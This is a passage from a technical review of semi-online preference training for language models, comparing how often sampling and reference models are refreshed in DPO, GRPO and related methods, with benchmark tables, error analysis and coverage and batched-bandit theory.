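The share of the online gain recovered is 0% if refreshing adds nothing to offline training and 100% if the semi-online run matches the online one. It can exceed 100% because semi-online runs sometimes score higher than online ones. The share is unreliable when online training gains little over offline training. A one-point error in the semi-online score moves the share by 25 percentage points if the online run leads the offline run by 4 points, but by only about 3 if the lead is 30 points.

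### Mathematics

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the trained Llama models on three problem sets. Math500 has 500 competition problems, AMC23 comes from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, and the NuminaMath test set has 1,980 problems held back from the collection that supplied the training problems. Each model answered every problem 50 times, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. The shares in the last two rows are calculated from these scores, with online DPO as the online endpoint.

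| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |
| Share recovered, $s = 100$ | 104% | 91% | 154% |
| Share recovered, $s = 10$ | 70% | 94% | 63% |

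Every run with refreshed samples beat the offline run on all three tests. Offline DPO raised the Math500 score by 6.3 points over the starting model, and online DPO added another 5.0.

The recovered share of the online gain ranges from 63% to 154%, and it doesn't fall as the refresh interval grows. On Math500 and AMC23, the run with $s = 100$ did better than the run with $s = 10$, although its samples were up to ten times as old. The AMC23 results are the least reliable of the three, with reported standard errors of 4 to 7 points around a gain of 4.1. NuminaMath has by far the most problems and the smallest standard errors, and both intervals recover a little over 90% of the gain on it.

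Lanchantin and colleagues report errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points on Math500 and describe them as standard errors over 50 random seeds, meaning 50 rounds of answers from one trained model. But if a model solves 58% of 500 problems, chance in its answers gives one round a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, and the average of 50 rounds a standard error of at most 0.3. The reported errors therefore look more like the spread between single rounds. If so, the averages are more precise than those errors suggest, and chance in the answers can't explain the 1.7-point difference between $s = 100$ and $s = 10$ on Math500. Either refreshing less often helped, which the NuminaMath scores don't support, or two training runs with similar settings can easily differ by a point or two.

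The second possibility matters for the shares because none of these error bars comes from repeating the training. Suppose a repeat moved the offline and online scores on Math500 by 1.5 points each. If they moved towards each other, the online gain would shrink to 2.0 points, and the shares would become 185% at $s = 100$ and 100% at $s = 10$. If they moved apart, the gain would grow to 8.0 points, and the shares would fall to 84% and 63%. The data are good enough to show that refreshing every 100 updates recovers most of the gain on mathematics, but not to distinguish a share of 85% from one of 100%.

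The choice of online method makes a difference of similar size. Lanchantin and colleagues also varied the number of responses that GRPO samples per problem. GRPO scored 55.7 on Math500 with four responses, 58.1 with eight and 57.6 with twelve. With four responses, it did worse than semi-online DPO at either interval. A team with a fixed amount of compute might gain more from sampling extra responses than from refreshing more often.

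All the DPO runs except the offline one also refreshed the reference model, so the gain in the table comes from both changes together.

Refreshing must become too rare to help at some interval longer than 100 updates, the longest finite interval tested, but the experiment doesn't show where.

### Chat

The chat runs give a cleaner comparison. All the DPO runs had the same loss settings, learning rate and frozen reference model, and differed only in how often the sampling model received new parameters. The prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT. Lanchantin and colleagues used only intervals of 5 and 10 because 32 updates already make a full pass through the prompts, and because they found $s = 100$ too unstable.

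They tested the models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two sets of chat requests in which a stronger model judges each answer against a fixed baseline's. The AlpacaEval win rate is corrected for length because judges tend to favour longer answers. GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o each judged both benchmarks, and the table below uses two of the four resulting columns.

| Training | AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
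|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |
| Share recovered, $s = 10$ | 95% | 39% |
| Share recovered, $s = 5$ | 85% | 95% |

The other two columns, AlpacaEval judged by GPT-4o and Arena-Hard judged by GPT-4-1106, probably have their headings swapped. The main table of chat results gives the starting model's AlpacaEval score under GPT-4o as 21.3. A later table in the same paper gives it as 32.0, the number the main table lists under Arena-Hard with GPT-4-1106. The online model's scores are exchanged in the same way. The error bars also fit a swap, because Lanchantin and colleagues give a single standard error for AlpacaEval and a two-sided interval for Arena-Hard, and the two columns have these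 reversed. However, the average improvements in their text (56.6% for AlpacaEval and 45.6% for Arena-Hard) match the printed headings, so any mistake also carried over into the prose.

If the headings of the two doubtful columns are swapped, the shares calculated from them stay the same. In those columns, $s = 10$ recovers 97% and 93% of the online gain, and $s = 5$ recovers 103% and 82%. At $s = 10$, the share recovered is therefore above 90% in three of the four columns and 39% on Arena-Hard judged by GPT-4o.

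That 39% is hard to dismiss as benchmark noise. The 95% interval for the $s = 10$ model is 41.4 to 44.6, well below the 47.6 to 52.0 for $s = 5$ and barely above the offline model's, which reaches 41.1. But GPT-4-1106, judging the same benchmark, put the $s = 10$ model almost level with the online one, whichever heading is right. GPT-4o rated that model's answers much less favorably than the older judge did. There is only one model at $s = 10$, so we can't know whether another run would have the same problem.

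On AlpacaEval, by contrast, $s = 10$ scored 2.9 points higher than $s = 5$. If the interval were causing these differences, the shorter one should score higher on both benchmarks. From the chat results, I think that both intervals recover most of the gain on most measures, that the one exception is a real feature of one trained model, and that the experiment can't rank $s = 5$ against $s = 10$.

The share of the gain recovered also depends on which online method is the endpoint. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o, GRPO scored higher than online DPO. With GRPO as the endpoint, $s = 10$ recovers 30% of the gain and $s = 5$ recovers 72%. On AlpacaEval, the order is reversed and both semi-online runs beat GRPO.

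Lanchantin and colleagues tested the checkpoint from each run that scored highest on held-out prompts, using length-adjusted scores from Athene-RM-8B, the reward model that had labelled the training pairs. The benchmark scores therefore describe each run at its best point and don't reflect any later decline. That suits a developer who also keeps the best checkpoint, but it may hide differences in stability between refresh intervals.

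These results all come from one starting model with eight billion parameters, a limit that Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to computing cost. They also cover only the task that the model trained on. Online DPO on chat prompts alone reduced the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, and training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3. Those mixed runs were all fully online, so nobody knows whether a longer interval would reduce or worsen such side effects.

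### One extra round of labels

Xu and colleagues studied the same question with human labelling in mind, so they varied the number of annotation phases $F$ under a fixed labelling budget. They trained Gemma-2b, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR task) and to give helpful answers. They used a reward model in place of human labellers, and evaluated the results by counting how often the same reward model scored a trained model's response above a text from the human-written reference set.

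The paper's method, BPO, refreshes the reference model along with the samples. With $F = 1$, it is the same as offline DPO. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

| Training | TL;DR | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO ($F = 1$) | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| BPO, $F = 2$ | 80.2 | 89.1 |
| On-policy DPO | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| On-policy BPO | 89.5 | 93.5 |
| Share recovered at $F = 2$, against on-policy DPO | 158% | 82% |
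| Share recovered at $F = 2$, against on-policy BPO | 47% | 61% |

One extra phase, with no extra labels, added 8.2 points on TL;DR and 6.9 on Helpfulness. Xu and colleagues report that the result matches or beats on-policy DPO.

On-policy BPO is the right endpoint for measuring how much is lost by refreshing less often. On-policy DPO keeps the reference model frozen, whereas BPO with $F = 2$ moves it, so comparing those two changes both the refresh interval and the treatment of the reference model. When both runs are BPO and only $F$ differs, one extra phase recovers about half of the online gain on TL;DR and three-fifths on Helpfulness. The choice of endpoint makes more difference on TL;DR because the two on-policy methods are further apart there. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred on-policy BPO to on-policy DPO 70% of the time on TL;DR and 57% on Helpfulness.

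Xu and colleagues also tried $F = 6$ and $F = 15$ on TL;DR and $F = 3$ on Helpfulness, and report that performance improved as $F$ rose. The gain was steep at the first step and continued after it, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues found flat scores between $s = 1$ and $s = 100$ in mathematics.

The two findings are compatible. With $F = 2$, the interval is 300 updates on TL;DR and 75 on Helpfulness, and the starting model generates half of the pairs. In the mathematics runs, the starting model's responses are used for only the first 100 updates. The learning rate was also fifty times higher in the BPO runs, so an interval of 75 may have covered a much larger change in the policy, although those runs trained LoRA adapters (small add-on weight matrices), which usually need a higher rate.

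The BPO experiment is valuable because its repeated training runs show how far a result can move by chance. The three offline DPO runs on Helpfulness scored 84.8, 85.8 and 76.0, a spread of almost ten points, which is larger than the 6.9 points gained from the second phase. On TL;DR, the three offline runs were within six points of each other, and the three on-policy DPO runs were within one. Based on the variation between runs, the gain from the second phase is about 3.5 times its standard error on TL;DR but only about twice on Helpfulness.

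Offline training with another preference loss, IPO, varied even more on Helpfulness, from 66.8 to 91.0. If offline runs generally vary this much, a study that trains each configuration once could easily over- or underestimate the online gain, and that error would affect every share calculated from it.

The BPO shares may not carry over to other settings because the reward model that labelled the training pairs also judged the results. Collecting more of its labels on the policy's current outputs is a good way to raise the scores it gives, which may inflate the gain from every additional phase. Lanchantin and colleagues avoided this by labelling with one model and judging with others.

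The other reason is that the size of the online gain depends heavily on the task. The BPO experiments included a third task, harmlessness, on which on-policy DPO scored 96.9 and offline DPO scored 77.5. This 19.4-point gain is by far the largest of the three, but the sweep over $F$ covered only TL;DR and Helpfulness. On-policy training also beat offline training on every task for IPO and a third loss, SLiC, but the experiments did not sweep $F$ for either loss.

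### Does the gain come from the reward model instead?

Online training's advantage may come from its reward model rather than from new samples. Iterative methods usually train a separate reward model to label each new round of responses, whereas offline DPO learns directly from the original labels. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that this extra model explains much of the gap.

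Iterative DPO benefits from a reward model even when that model learns only from the offline pairs and so can't contain any information they lack. The researchers suggest that a reward model extracts the preferences from the pairs better than a DPO policy can.

The DPO loss uses the policy as a preference model, which Zhang and colleagues call implicit preference modelling. An explicit preference model instead reads a response and outputs one score. In Pythia-1.4B, the layer that produces this score has about 2,000 parameters, compared with roughly 103 million for the layer that produces token probabilities.

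A bigger family of possible functions is harder to learn from limited data. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a model chooses the best fit from a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the true preference function, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ its expected squared error, measured by a standard distance between probabilities, is at most

$$\frac{2 \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}$$

after $n$ comparisons. The bound grows with the size of the set, so it is looser for the implicit model. A looser upper bound doesn't prove a larger error, and neural networks aren't finite sets, so the experiments have to carry most of the weight.

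In one of these, Zhang and colleagues labelled each training pair at random and trained both kinds of model from the same starting point. The DPO policy memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and its predictions on clean validation pairs got worse. The explicit model didn't learn the random labels at all. Real preference labels contain mistakes, and this result suggests that DPO is more likely than the explicit model to learn them.

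Their proposed method, DP3O, gives offline DPO the benefit of a reward model without any new samples. It first trains an explicit preference model on the offline pairs. For each pair, that model gives a probability $\hat{p}$ that the chosen response is better, and DP3O mixes this with the original label to form a target:

$$q = \alpha + (1 - \alpha)\,\hat{p}$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}} = -\,q \log p_\theta - (1-q) \log (1 - p_\theta)$$

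where $p_\theta$ is the policy's own probability for the label, the $\sigma$ term in the DPO loss. With $\alpha = 1$ the target is always 1 and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

DP3O limits the effect of a doubtful label on the policy because it weights each update by $q - p_\theta$ instead of DPO's $1 - p_\theta$. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.5$ and the preference model gives the label a 60% chance of being right, so that $q = 0.8$. When the policy reaches $p_\theta = 0.73$, DPO still pushes the two responses apart with a weight of 0.27, while DP3O's weight is only 0.07. At $p_\theta = 0.9$, the DP3O weight is negative, so the update pulls the responses back together, while DPO keeps pushing them apart.

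The main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and about 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A larger reward model supplied the true preferences and served as the final judge. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight new responses per prompt. In an additional run, iterative DPO still used new samples but scored them with the policy's own implicit preference model instead of a separate one. The win rate below is the average of the win rates against the starting model's responses and against the dataset's preferred responses.

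| Method | New samples | Separate preference model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | No | 63.26 |
| DP3O | No | Yes | 67.95 |
| Iterative DPO, labels from the policy itself | Yes | No | 66.76 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | Yes | 72.69 |
| Iterative DP3O | Yes | Yes, with soft labels | 74.25 |

Iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 9.4 points. Without the separate preference model, the lead shrinks to 3.5 points, so Zhang and colleagues are right that the scorer accounts for a large part of the gap in their set-up. But when the scorer stays the same, new samples still add 3.5 points without a separate model and between 4.7 and 6.3 points with one, depending on whether the iterative run uses hard or soft labels. The separate model adds 4.7 points without new samples and 5.9 with them. In this experiment, new samples and the separate model contribute about equally, and neither makes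 the other redundant. With 2,500 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about one point, not counting variation between training runs.

The benefit of soft labels alone looks modest at a larger scale. With Mistral-7B, DP3O scored 17.6 on length-corrected AlpacaEval and DPO scored 15.1. With Llama-3-8B, DP3O scored 19.3 and DPO scored 18.2.

The offline runs used for the shares calculated above also had a separate scorer. In the chat runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, Athene-RM-8B ranked the responses in every run, including the offline one, and AlpacaEval still rose from 53.2 to 83.1. The mathematics runs all used the same verifier, and the BPO runs used the same reward model for every value of $F$. So the explanation that Zhang and colleagues give can't account for the gap in any of these experiments.

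In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) compared two ways of training Llama3-8B-Instruct: on offline pairs written by other models, and on pairs it wrote for the same prompts as it trained. One reward model, ArmoRM, scored both sets. Online training still gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training for DPO, GRPO and KTO, a loss for unpaired feedback.

A scorer that misjudges text from the changing policy would spoil the benefit of refreshing. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by flipping some of the training labels before fitting the preference model. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO led offline DPO by only 5.3 points, down from 9.4. With 45% flipped, the labels were nearly random, and the iterative win rate fell from 19.3 in the first round to 12.8 in the second and 11.3 in the third, against 37.6 for offline DPO. With each refresh,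 the bad scorer could push the policy further in the wrong direction. The shares of the online gain given in this section assume a scorer good enough for online training to help.

### A sweep with no plateau

The flat scores between $s = 1$ and $s = 100$ in mathematics come from DPO, since the GRPO runs were all online. Liu and colleagues tried a long interval with GRPO, also on mathematics, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They compared ordinary online GRPO with a run that sampled 64 times as many responses once every 64 updates. Both runs used the same amount of data, but the one with the longer interval ended up significantly worse.

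They then kept the same sampling interval but changed the loss. Their version of GRPO limits each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss, and refreshes the reference model separately from the samples. With this version, sampling every 64 updates closed the gap with the online run within 1,000 updates. After 1,600 updates, both runs solved 59.3% of the test problems, with an uncertainty of 1.9 points.

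Plain GRPO lost a significant part of its performance at an interval of 64, while DPO lost little or nothing at an interval of 100 on a similar kind of task. That fits how the two losses work, because GRPO depends on importance ratios, which old samples make unreliable, and DPO doesn't. But the experiments also differ in model size and other training settings, and neither group ran plain DPO and plain GRPO at the same long interval on the same model.

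## Why might a few refreshes be enough?

One explanation for the flat scores in mathematics is that refreshing helps mainly by giving the policy better responses to compare, and a few refreshes are enough to provide them. A sampling model that provides such responses has good coverage, which means it often writes the kind of response that the ideal policy $\pi^*$ would write. Here $\pi^*$ is the exact solution from the derivation of the DPO loss.

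### Coverage with two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The starting model writes A 1% of the time, and the ideal policy would write it 50% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, A's reward must be 0.46 higher than B's, since turning odds of 1 to 99 into even odds takes a factor of $99 \approx e^{0.46/0.1}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people then prefer A to B 61% of the time.

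The starting model now writes 1,000 pairs of responses and a labeller marks the better one in each. About 980 of the pairs are B against B. These have no effect on the policy, because the two log-ratios in the DPO loss are equal and cancel. Only about 20 pairs compare A with B, so the estimate of the 61% preference has a standard error of 11 points. Dividing by the small $\beta$ magnifies that error. An estimate one standard error too low would leave A at 1%, and one standard error too high would put it at 99%.

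Suppose training on these pairs brings A up to 20%. If the sampling model is then refreshed, 320 of the next 1,000 pairs compare A with B, and the range for A's probability shrinks to between 24% and 76%. Even the ideal policy would produce only 500 useful pairs, for a range of 29% to 71%. The first refresh therefore multiplies the number of useful pairs by sixteen, and all later refreshes together can increase that number by only about half.

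Two long responses from a real model are almost never identical, but the same problem arises with kinds of response. For example, hard mathematics problems rarely yield a preference pair.

### The setting of the theorems

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turn this intuition into theorems about DPO in rounds. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. Each response has a list of $d$ fixed features, $\phi(x,y)$, and the policy reweights the starting model $\pi_0$ according to them:

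$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$$

This is a linear softmax policy, in which training changes only the $d$ weights in $\theta$. It simplifies a real language model, whose internal features also change during training. The starting model has $\theta = 0$, and the ideal policy has weights $\theta^*$ within distance $R$ of zero.

Kim and colleagues measure a model's coverage by how much the features vary among its responses. The two-response example needs only one feature, equal to 1 for A and 0 for B. If a model writes A with probability $p$, the variance of this feature is $p(1-p)$, which is half the chance that a pair compares A with B. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the ideal policy's variance divided by the sampling model's, so a larger $C$ means worse coverage. In the example, $C$ is 25 for the starting model, 1.6 after the refresh, and 1 for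 the ideal policy. With many features, $C$ is the largest such ratio over all their combinations.

The coefficient depends on the distance $r$ between the sampling model's weights and $\theta^*$. Kim and colleagues show that its worst case within that distance, $C(r)$, is at most $e^{2r}$. This bound falls exponentially towards 1 as the weights approach $\theta^*$.

### The limit on offline samples

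Suppose that a learner has $n$ labelled pairs, all from the starting model. Kim and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can guarantee an error much below

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{C/n}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the learned weights and $\theta^*$, and $C$ is the coefficient at distance $R$. The learner therefore needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. The limit applies to DPO and to every other loss, because the pairs themselves lack the information.

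The proof uses possible ideal policies that all spread their probability almost evenly over $d$ responses, and a starting model that rarely writes some of those responses. A starting model with good coverage would do much better. If another language model wrote the dataset, that model's coverage matters instead. Earlier work showed that any learner starting from $\pi_0$, online or offline, may need roughly $C$ samples before it learns anything useful. The new result describes how slowly the error falls after that point if the samples never change.

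### Why each round makes the next one better

In the online algorithm that Kim and colleagues study, the current policy writes $n$ new pairs in each round. The trainer then finds the weights that minimise the DPO loss on those pairs alone, with the starting model as the reference throughout. If the policy that wrote the pairs was at distance $r_k$ from the ideal one, the new policy is, with high probability, within

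$$r_{k+1} = \sqrt{a\, C(r_k)}$$

of it, where $a$ is roughly proportional to $1/n$. A shorter distance means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative and the next distance shorter still. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. The policy needs no special exploration, since it gets better samples simply by becoming a better policy.

The table shows this recursion for $C(r) = e^{2r}$, a starting distance of 2.5 and $a = 0.02$. The last column gives the corresponding guarantee for offline training on the same total number of pairs.

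| Round | Coverage coefficient of the sampling model | Distance after the round | Distance offline, same total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 31 | 0.79 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

Offline training would need about 100 rounds' worth of pairs to reach the same distance as five refreshed rounds. Most of the improvement comes in the first three or four rounds. After that, coverage is nearly perfect, and only larger batches can reduce the error much further.

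The recursion also needs a large enough batch to guarantee progress in the first round. With 40% as many pairs per round, $a$ rises to 0.05 and the guaranteed distance after round one is 2.7, which is no better than the starting distance.

### 400C against 3C

Ignoring constants and some logarithms, the total numbers of pairs needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ are

$$n_{\text{offline}} \approx \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{rounds}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

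For an error of 0.05, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 400 and $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 3. If we also drop $R$, offline training needs $400C$ pairs and training in rounds needs about $3C$.

The $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ term reduces the advantage of training in rounds. Since $C$ can't exceed $e^{2R}$, a coefficient of 1,000 requires $R$ to be at least about 3.5. The two terms for training in rounds are then about 4,900 and 4,200, so the total is about 5,000 pairs, still 80 times fewer than the 400,000 needed offline. But if the starting model already has a $C$ close to 1, both approaches need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pairs and refreshing saves almost nothing. Refreshing therefore helps more when the starting model rarely writes good responses.

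Kim and colleagues also show that unequal batches work better than equal ones. If $C(r)$ grows fast enough with distance, the number of rounds need not depend on $\varepsilon$. The learner starts with a large batch while coverage is poor, uses smaller ones as coverage improves, and ends with another large batch for precision.

### Getting down to two rounds

A modified sampler removes $C$ from the total. In each round, it draws half the pairs from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that Kim and colleagues compute before training. They build this distribution from G-optimal designs, a statistical tool for choosing measurements that minimize the uncertainty of the least certain prediction. In the two-response example, such a design would choose A and B equally often, so half of its pairs would be useful however rarely the starting model writes A.

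The design pairs in round one give the learner a policy with good coverage. In round two, the learner uses samples from that policy to accurately estimate the probabilities that matter most under the ideal policy. Two rounds of about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs are enough, whereas an earlier algorithm with a similar batch size needs at least on the order of $d$ rounds.

This seems hard to do with a language model, because the learner must know the features in advance and compute a design over all possible responses to every prompt. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the learner can avoid computing a design for each prompt, and their experiments don't include the method. The two-round result shows that well-chosen offline data could replace many refreshes, but it doesn't show how to choose that data for text.

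### What happened in the experiments

Kim and colleagues tested ordinary on-policy DPO on two tasks. For TL;DR summaries, each round began with Pythia-1.4B writing two responses to each prompt. A larger Pythia reward model labelled them, and the trainer made one pass over the pairs before the next round. The offline runs instead made five passes over the first round's pairs. Averaged over five repeats, the refreshed runs improved in reward and win rate over five rounds. The offline runs levelled off early and declined after their first pass.

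The chat experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the model to train and ArmoRM as the labeller. The scores below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 31.97. Preference distillation replaces DPO's hard label with the reward model's probability that one response is better.

| Method | Three passes, no refresh | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
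| DPO | 41.26 | 39.83 | 43.16 | 45.44 |
| Preference distillation | 36.45 | 37.89 | 41.38 | 43.99 |

After the same number of passes, the refreshed runs lead the offline runs by 4.2 points with DPO and 7.5 with distillation. The gains shrink with each round of DPO, from 7.9 to 3.3 to 2.3 points, as expected if the early refreshes matter most. The refreshed and offline DPO runs scored similarly on tests of general ability, although the offline run did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods (57.16 against 55.54).

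These results fit the theory, but they don't separate the effect of coverage from other benefits of fresh samples. Kim and colleagues didn't measure $C$ for any language model. They also didn't test more frequent refreshes, so the chat scores don't show how close three rounds come to the gain from fully online training.

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, too, the policy improved with each round. Iterative DPO had an average win rate of 41.2 after round one, when it had trained on only a third of the prompts, using responses from the starting model. It reached 61.8 after round two and overtook offline DPO only in round three.

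### What older theory says about the number of rounds

Statisticians have studied the same question in clinical trials. Doctors treat patients in groups, so the results from one group can influence only the treatment of later groups. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) models a trial with two treatments and $T$ patients, treated in $M$ batches. The paper measures a strategy by its regret, the total benefit lost by giving patients the worse treatment.

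Their strategy gives both treatments equally often and tests for a clear winner after each batch. Once there is one, every remaining patient gets it. If no winner has emerged by the last batch, everyone in that batch gets the treatment with the better average so far. A doctor who could adapt after every patient would have a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. With $M$ batches, it is about

$$T^{1/(2 - 2^{1-M})}$$

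For 10,000 patients, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 10,000 with one batch, 464 with two, 193 with three and 136 with four, compared with 100 for the fully adaptive doctor. Going from one batch to two removes 96% of the excess regret. The number of batches needed to match the adaptive doctor grows very slowly with the number of patients $T$, as $\log \log T$.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extend the result to any number of treatments and prove that no strategy can do substantially better with the same number of batches, even if it chooses the batch sizes as results arrive. They also show that when the best treatment leads by a clear margin, matching the much lower regret of an adaptive strategy takes nearly $\log T$ batches, or up to about nine for 10,000 patients. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that increasing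 the number of batches from a fixed multiple of $\log T$ to $T$ improves the regret by no more than a constant factor.

Similar results hold when the learner sees comparisons, as in preference labels, rather than measured outcomes. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) studies a learner that compares $K$ options in pairs and drops the clear losers after each round. With $T$ comparisons split into $B$ rounds, its regret grows with $T^{1/B}$, and the paper's lower bound contains the same factor. For 10,000 comparisons, this factor is 10,000 with one round, 100 with two and 10 with four. With about $\log T$ rounds, the learner nearly matches one that adapts after every comparison. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) points out that one of these regret bounds also grows with $K^2$, which more rounds can't remove.

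Reinforcement learning has a version of this problem in which each choice affects the situations the learner meets next. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) treats offline learning as having no adaptivity and online learning as allowing the policy to change after every attempt. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020) introduced deployment efficiency, which counts how often the data-collecting policy changes. Its method, BREMEN, learned successful policies from scratch in 5 to 10 deployments, while most earlier algorithms failed under the same limit. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Huang, Chen and colleagues proved lower bounds on the number of deployments a learner needs, even when each deployment can supply a large batch of data.

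This work suggests that a learner needs between a few rounds and a few dozen, rather than thousands. But the bandit results measure regret, which counts every bad choice made during learning, while a developer training a language model usually cares only about the final policy. So the two-round sampler doesn't contradict *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024), which proves that no algorithm with one or two batches can achieve the best possible long-run regret. Regret is a better measure for products like Cursor's, where real users receive the samples.

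The two views also give different advice about when to refresh. For 10,000 patients and three batches, the worst-case schedule of Gao and colleagues ends the first batch after about 190 patients and the second after about 2,700. Its batches start small because mistakes on early patients count. Kim and colleagues start with a large batch because a small one may not contain enough useful pairs to improve the policy. A constant sync interval follows neither schedule. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) studies the case where an outside process fixes the update times, and gives as one reason that system-level updates may have to wait for synchronization.

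### If only the best answer matters

The gap between $C/\varepsilon^2$ and $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ depends on the learner's goal. Kim and colleagues require the learner to match the whole ideal distribution, including the probabilities of mediocre responses. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, requires only that the learned reward model rank the best response first. In that case, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of offline comparisons, so a learner with samples from the starting model alone needs only on the order of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons.

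If this held in practice, offline training would need few refreshes. However, the result requires that, under every reward function the learner considers, each prompt has a single best response that beats all others by a fixed margin. A mathematics verifier breaks this condition because it gives the same reward to every correct solution. The constant in Kang's exponent can also be very small if the starting model rarely writes the responses that matter. In the two-response example, only 2% of the pairs contain any information about the ranking of A and B.

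Kang's criterion also applies to a system that searches for the response with the highest learned reward. A chatbot instead samples from its policy, so the probabilities of all its responses matter. Online training produced large gains in the chat experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, which suggests that offline DPO, at least, leaves a lot of room for improvement when responses are sampled from the policy.

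### How well the theory fits real runs

The theorems describe a much more thorough procedure than semi-online training with a short interval. Kim and colleagues assume that the trainer finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss on each new batch. But a mathematics run with $s = 10$ takes only ten gradient steps, on about 320 pairs, before the samples are refreshed.

Taken literally, the guarantee doesn't apply to such a run, because the one-round result requires more than a million pairs per round even with only ten features, perfect coverage and $\beta = 1/R$. Constants in such proofs are usually very loose, so 320 pairs may still be enough, but nobody can use the theorems to calculate a good sync interval.

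In real training, each round also continues from the current parameters, so the policy keeps much of what it learned from earlier batches, and many small rounds can add up to the effect of one large one. The theorems don't account for this advantage, because the algorithm of Kim and colleagues fits each round's weights using only that round's pairs.

There is some theoretical reason to make several updates between refreshes. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) considers a mediocre response that loses to a better one in the first round. If the trainer makes only one update, the policy may still write the mediocre response in the next round, where it could be paired with an even worse one and win. Training would then raise its probability again. Several updates on the first batch would make the response rare enough to avoid this. Fully online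 DPO scores well, so the effect doesn't have to be serious, but it is one reason $s = 1$ might not be the best setting.

The assumption of exact labels matters more. Kim and colleagues note that if the labeller is wrong, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead of the true ones. This happened when Zhang and colleagues made the labels nearly random, and each refresh made the policy worse. Better coverage gives the labeller more relevant pairs to judge, but it doesn't correct the labeller's errors.

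Experiments with long rounds come closest to the theory, such as the BPO runs of Xu and colleagues, where each of the two phases contained thousands of pairs. Coverage explains well why one refresh helped so much there and why further phases helped less. It also suggests a reason for the plateau in mathematics, since the sampling model needs to be close to the ideal policy, not the current one. If the policy from 100 updates ago already writes a good mix of right and wrong answers, its pairs may be almost as informative as new ones. This argument is specific to losses like DPO's, because in policy-gradient training old samples can also bias the update itself.

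Coverage doesn't explain why Lanchantin and colleagues found $s = 100$ too unstable for chat, or why their $s = 10$ model had one poor chat score. In the theory, the trainer always finds the minimum of the loss, so there is no learning rate and a run can't diverge between refreshes. Real runs can diverge, which may limit the refresh interval long before the samples stop being informative. The theory also keeps the starting model as the reference in every round, but the mathematics runs that produced the plateau replaced it at each refresh.

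## Should the reference model be refreshed along with the samples?

Lanchantin and colleagues replaced the reference model at each refresh when training on mathematics but not on chat. This choice affects which policy training moves toward and how quickly it gets there.

### What a reset does to the target

With a frozen reference, every round of DPO has the same solution, however often the samples change:

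$$\pi^* \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Fresh samples help the trainer estimate this policy more accurately, but they don't move it.

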